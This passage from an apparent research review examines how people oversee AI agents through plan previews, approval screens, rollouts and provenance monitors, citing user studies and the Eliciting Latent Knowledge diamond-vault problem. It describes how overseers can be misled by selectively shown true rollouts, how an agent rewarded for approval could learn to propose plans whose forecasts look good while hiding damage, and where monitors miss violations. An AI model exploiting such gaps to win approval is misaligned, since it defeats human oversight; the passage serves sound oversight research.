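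In one test, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The dashboard showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car braked in the same place. The planned path passes the test of plan adherence but lacks coverage. It could not have shown why the car braked, because a path that ends in a stop looks the same whatever the reason for stopping.

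In another test, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and separate safety rules had stopped the car. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can improve a person's decisions about when to rely on an agent, though it comes from a few test drives.

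Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of three such situations to 120 people online and asked how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 3.37 among those who saw the concepts and 5.46 among those who read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Seeing the concepts gave people a rival explanation, so a confident but false one might have lowered agreement just as much. In one of the three situations, the concepts came from a separate classifier that had no influence on the driving, which makes that explanation post-hoc. The labels are also unreliable, since on average only 23% of the concepts the software detected were present.

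### Approving a plan before it runs

Many language-model agents now pause for approval before they act, and users seem to want this. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally (2026) had 20 students complete everyday tasks with an agent. The students regretted delegating when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the result a success. But users who want a preview may still be unable to spot what is wrong with it.

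*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people overseeing an agent on six tasks, such as booking flights and exchanging currency. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into one action, so the plan clearly influenced its actions. Some participants could edit the plan first, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

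Being able to edit the plan did not make people better at judging it. The original plan for the currency task combined two transactions in one step, so the agent always left one out. Of the participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80–89% trusted it to produce the right result. Letting participants edit it raised the success rate only from 0% to 10–13%.

Editing also made good plans worse. Three of the six plans started with a perfect quality score of 5 out of 5, and participants' edits lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89–95% with the original plan and 75–82% when people could edit it.

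The researchers counted trust as well placed if people trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one, but a plan's quality didn't always determine whether the agent succeeded. The plan for a trip to Japan was perfect, and most people trusted it, yet the agent succeeded only 6% of the time without help because it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. A flawed plan for paying a credit card bill worked 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable.

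These plans listed actions but not their predicted results. A rollout that ended with the predicted bank balances might have exposed the missing transaction, since people can check a balance without knowing how the software reads a plan. A rollout would not have helped with the trip if it assumed the right itinerary. Newer agents make fewer such basic mistakes than GPT-3.5, so the ones left for overseers to find may be subtler.

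Even a detailed record can mislead overseers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, watch it work and read a log of its steps. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts that ran to completion in the first study gave a wrong result. In one, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

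In the second study, people judged whether an answer the agent had already given was correct. They found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most when shown a summary of the task's requirements and how the agent had met them. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers designed a new display around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but the combination should worry designers, because an overseer can feel better informed without catching more mistakes.

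A study with more decisions suggests that telling overseers an action's consequence is more useful than showing them the agent's earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice data into that file.

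Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

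In the invoice example, the last screen stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence reduced approvals of unsafe requests by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the stated consequence.

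The statement is a short forecast, but the agent doesn't write it. A separate monitor records the agent's actions, tracks which files came from which data and never reads the agent's own account. The overseer's best information therefore came from outside the agent. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor missed 13 of 120 violations.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept people alert. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness, because people who see many prompts start approving them without looking. Showing a rollout with every request could worsen this fatigue by giving people more to read.

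### The missing comparison with post-hoc rationales

None of these studies directly compared an agent's own rollouts with post-hoc rationales. Amitai and colleagues compared simulated outcomes with reward bars, and Hossain and colleagues compared two arrangements of the same facts. In the studies of value learners, van der Waa and colleagues used a survey to compare explanations that all came from simulations, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared their explanations with numbers and heatmaps. It is therefore unknown whether people oversee an agent better when its explanation is the computation that chose the action.

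An experiment with the delivery robot could test this with three groups. The first would see the robot's original comparison of the two routes. The second would read a rationale from a language model that knew only the floor plan and the route taken. The third would see rollouts from a model the robot did not use, to check whether any detailed prediction helps as much as the robot's own. All three groups would predict which route the robot would take after someone moved the trolleys, diagnose a bad choice and decide which trips to stop.

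The experiment would have to include trips on which the robot chose badly. If it always chose well, an explanation that only made people more likely to approve would look helpful. The groups would probably differ most in unusual situations, because a good post-hoc rationale can describe what an agent normally does.

### Misleading people with true rollouts

Whoever chooses which rollouts to show can mislead an overseer without showing a false one. Suppose a manufacturer wants permission for the delivery robot to use the corridor. Of the robot's 100 simulated corridor trips, 10 met a blockage, but the manufacturer shows only 10 of the 90 clear ones. Each is a real part of the robot's computation and could match a later trip exactly, but an overseer would conclude that the corridor is always clear. Showing only the misleading branch from a tree search is the same problem with a single rollout.

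The overseer can't detect the trick from the ten trips alone, because a fair random sample of ten would contain no blockage about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 50 trips the figure falls to 0.5%, but few people would watch 50 videos. A count of the blocked trips is harder to distort, if it covers every trip.

Frost and colleagues' results show that rollouts can badly mislead people even when nobody intends it. Their random videos fairly represented the agent's behaviour in its training room, yet people who watched them did far worse than chance at recognising its behaviour elsewhere. Requiring random sampling is therefore not enough if the manufacturer chooses which situations to sample from. An agent rewarded for overseers' approval during training could also learn to select favourable rollouts without anyone planning it.

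One remedy is to let the overseer choose the foil. Symbolic planners already allow this, and Amitai and colleagues suggest it as an extension of their method, which uses the agent's second-best action as the default foil. If the overseer asks about the lift, the manufacturer can't leave it out. It would also help if overseers wrote down what they expected before seeing the agent's proposal, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends for keeping people mentally engaged. The foil would then come from their own judgement rather than from what the display suggested.

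This remedy depends on the overseer thinking of the right question. Someone who has never seen trolleys in the corridor may not ask about a blocked trip. The answer may also be inaccurate, since learned models such as MuZero's tend to make their worst predictions about actions the agent rarely takes. To get a fair picture, the overseer should be able to choose the situation as well as the action, and see how many simulations led to each outcome.

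Another remedy is to keep every forecast and compare it with what happened. If the display implies that the corridor is never blocked but the true rate is 10%, there is a 95% chance of at least one blockage within 29 trips. The comparison works only for actions the robot takes. If the manufacturer instead exaggerates the delays in the corridor, the robot will keep using the lift and nobody will find out.

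### Forecasts of what a camera will show

A deeper problem arises even if the overseer sees every forecast and every forecast is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe it in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, which usually means that the diamond is still in place.

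Some series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft and the picture internally. But the forecast shows only a diamond, so people would approve the actions.

This forecast could pass all four tests of a rollout. The system chooses the plan because of the video, so changing the video would change the choice. When the system carries out the plan, the cameras show exactly what it predicted. The forecast also passes the coverage test in a narrow sense, because the deciding reason was that the video looked good. The overseer therefore has a faithful explanation of the choice but is still wrong about the diamond.

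The problem can arise without a thief or deliberate deception. Suppose a bumpy route shakes the delivery robot's parcel and breaks the glass inside without marking the box. Of every 100 routes the robot could propose, 80 deliver the glass intact, 19 visibly crush the box and 1 breaks the glass but leaves the box unmarked. If the robot proposed routes at random and an overseer approved every forecast that ended with an undamaged box, about 1 in 81 approved trips would break the glass.

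Suppose the robot's training rewards it for approved forecasts and fast trips, and the bumpy route is slightly faster than the others. The robot would learn to propose that route every time. Approval would rise from 81% to 100%, and the share of approved trips that break the glass would rise from about 1% to 100%. A robot that searches more thoroughly for forecasts people will approve is more likely to find ones that look better than they are.

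An overseer who compares forecasts with outcomes has to use evidence that the forecast didn't cover, such as what the recipient finds on opening the parcel. If the overseer checks with the same camera, the footage will match the forecast even if the delivery failed. Adding sensors makes a failure harder to hide, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that a capable enough system could find plans that fool those too.

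Training the predictor only for accuracy, and never for approval, removes any reward for biasing its forecasts. This isn't enough by itself, because the search can still pick a plan whose accurate forecast happens to look good. Rewarding the robot for deliveries that someone has inspected would be safer, but inspection is slow and comes too late for irreversible actions.

A more ambitious reply is to train another network, a reporter, to answer questions such as "is the glass broken?" from the predictor's internal numbers. But people can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that describes what the predictor represents would do well on those cases, but so would one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the overseer needs the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu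 did not find a training method that reliably produces the first kind of reporter.

The strongest form of the argument assumes a predictor that understands the situation better than its overseers do. The video models in current robots still lose track of objects, so their forecasts are more likely to be wrong than to be correct but misleading. But a sensor can mislead an overseer in the simpler way, by leaving out something that matters, as the request to send report.csv did.

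Hossain and colleagues' monitor suits that kind of case because it tracks where the data came from instead of how the file looks. Blocking every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess reduced the number of test runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. But the monitor depends on complete records, and its detection rate for multi-step violations fell from 86% to 64% when the researchers removed part of them.
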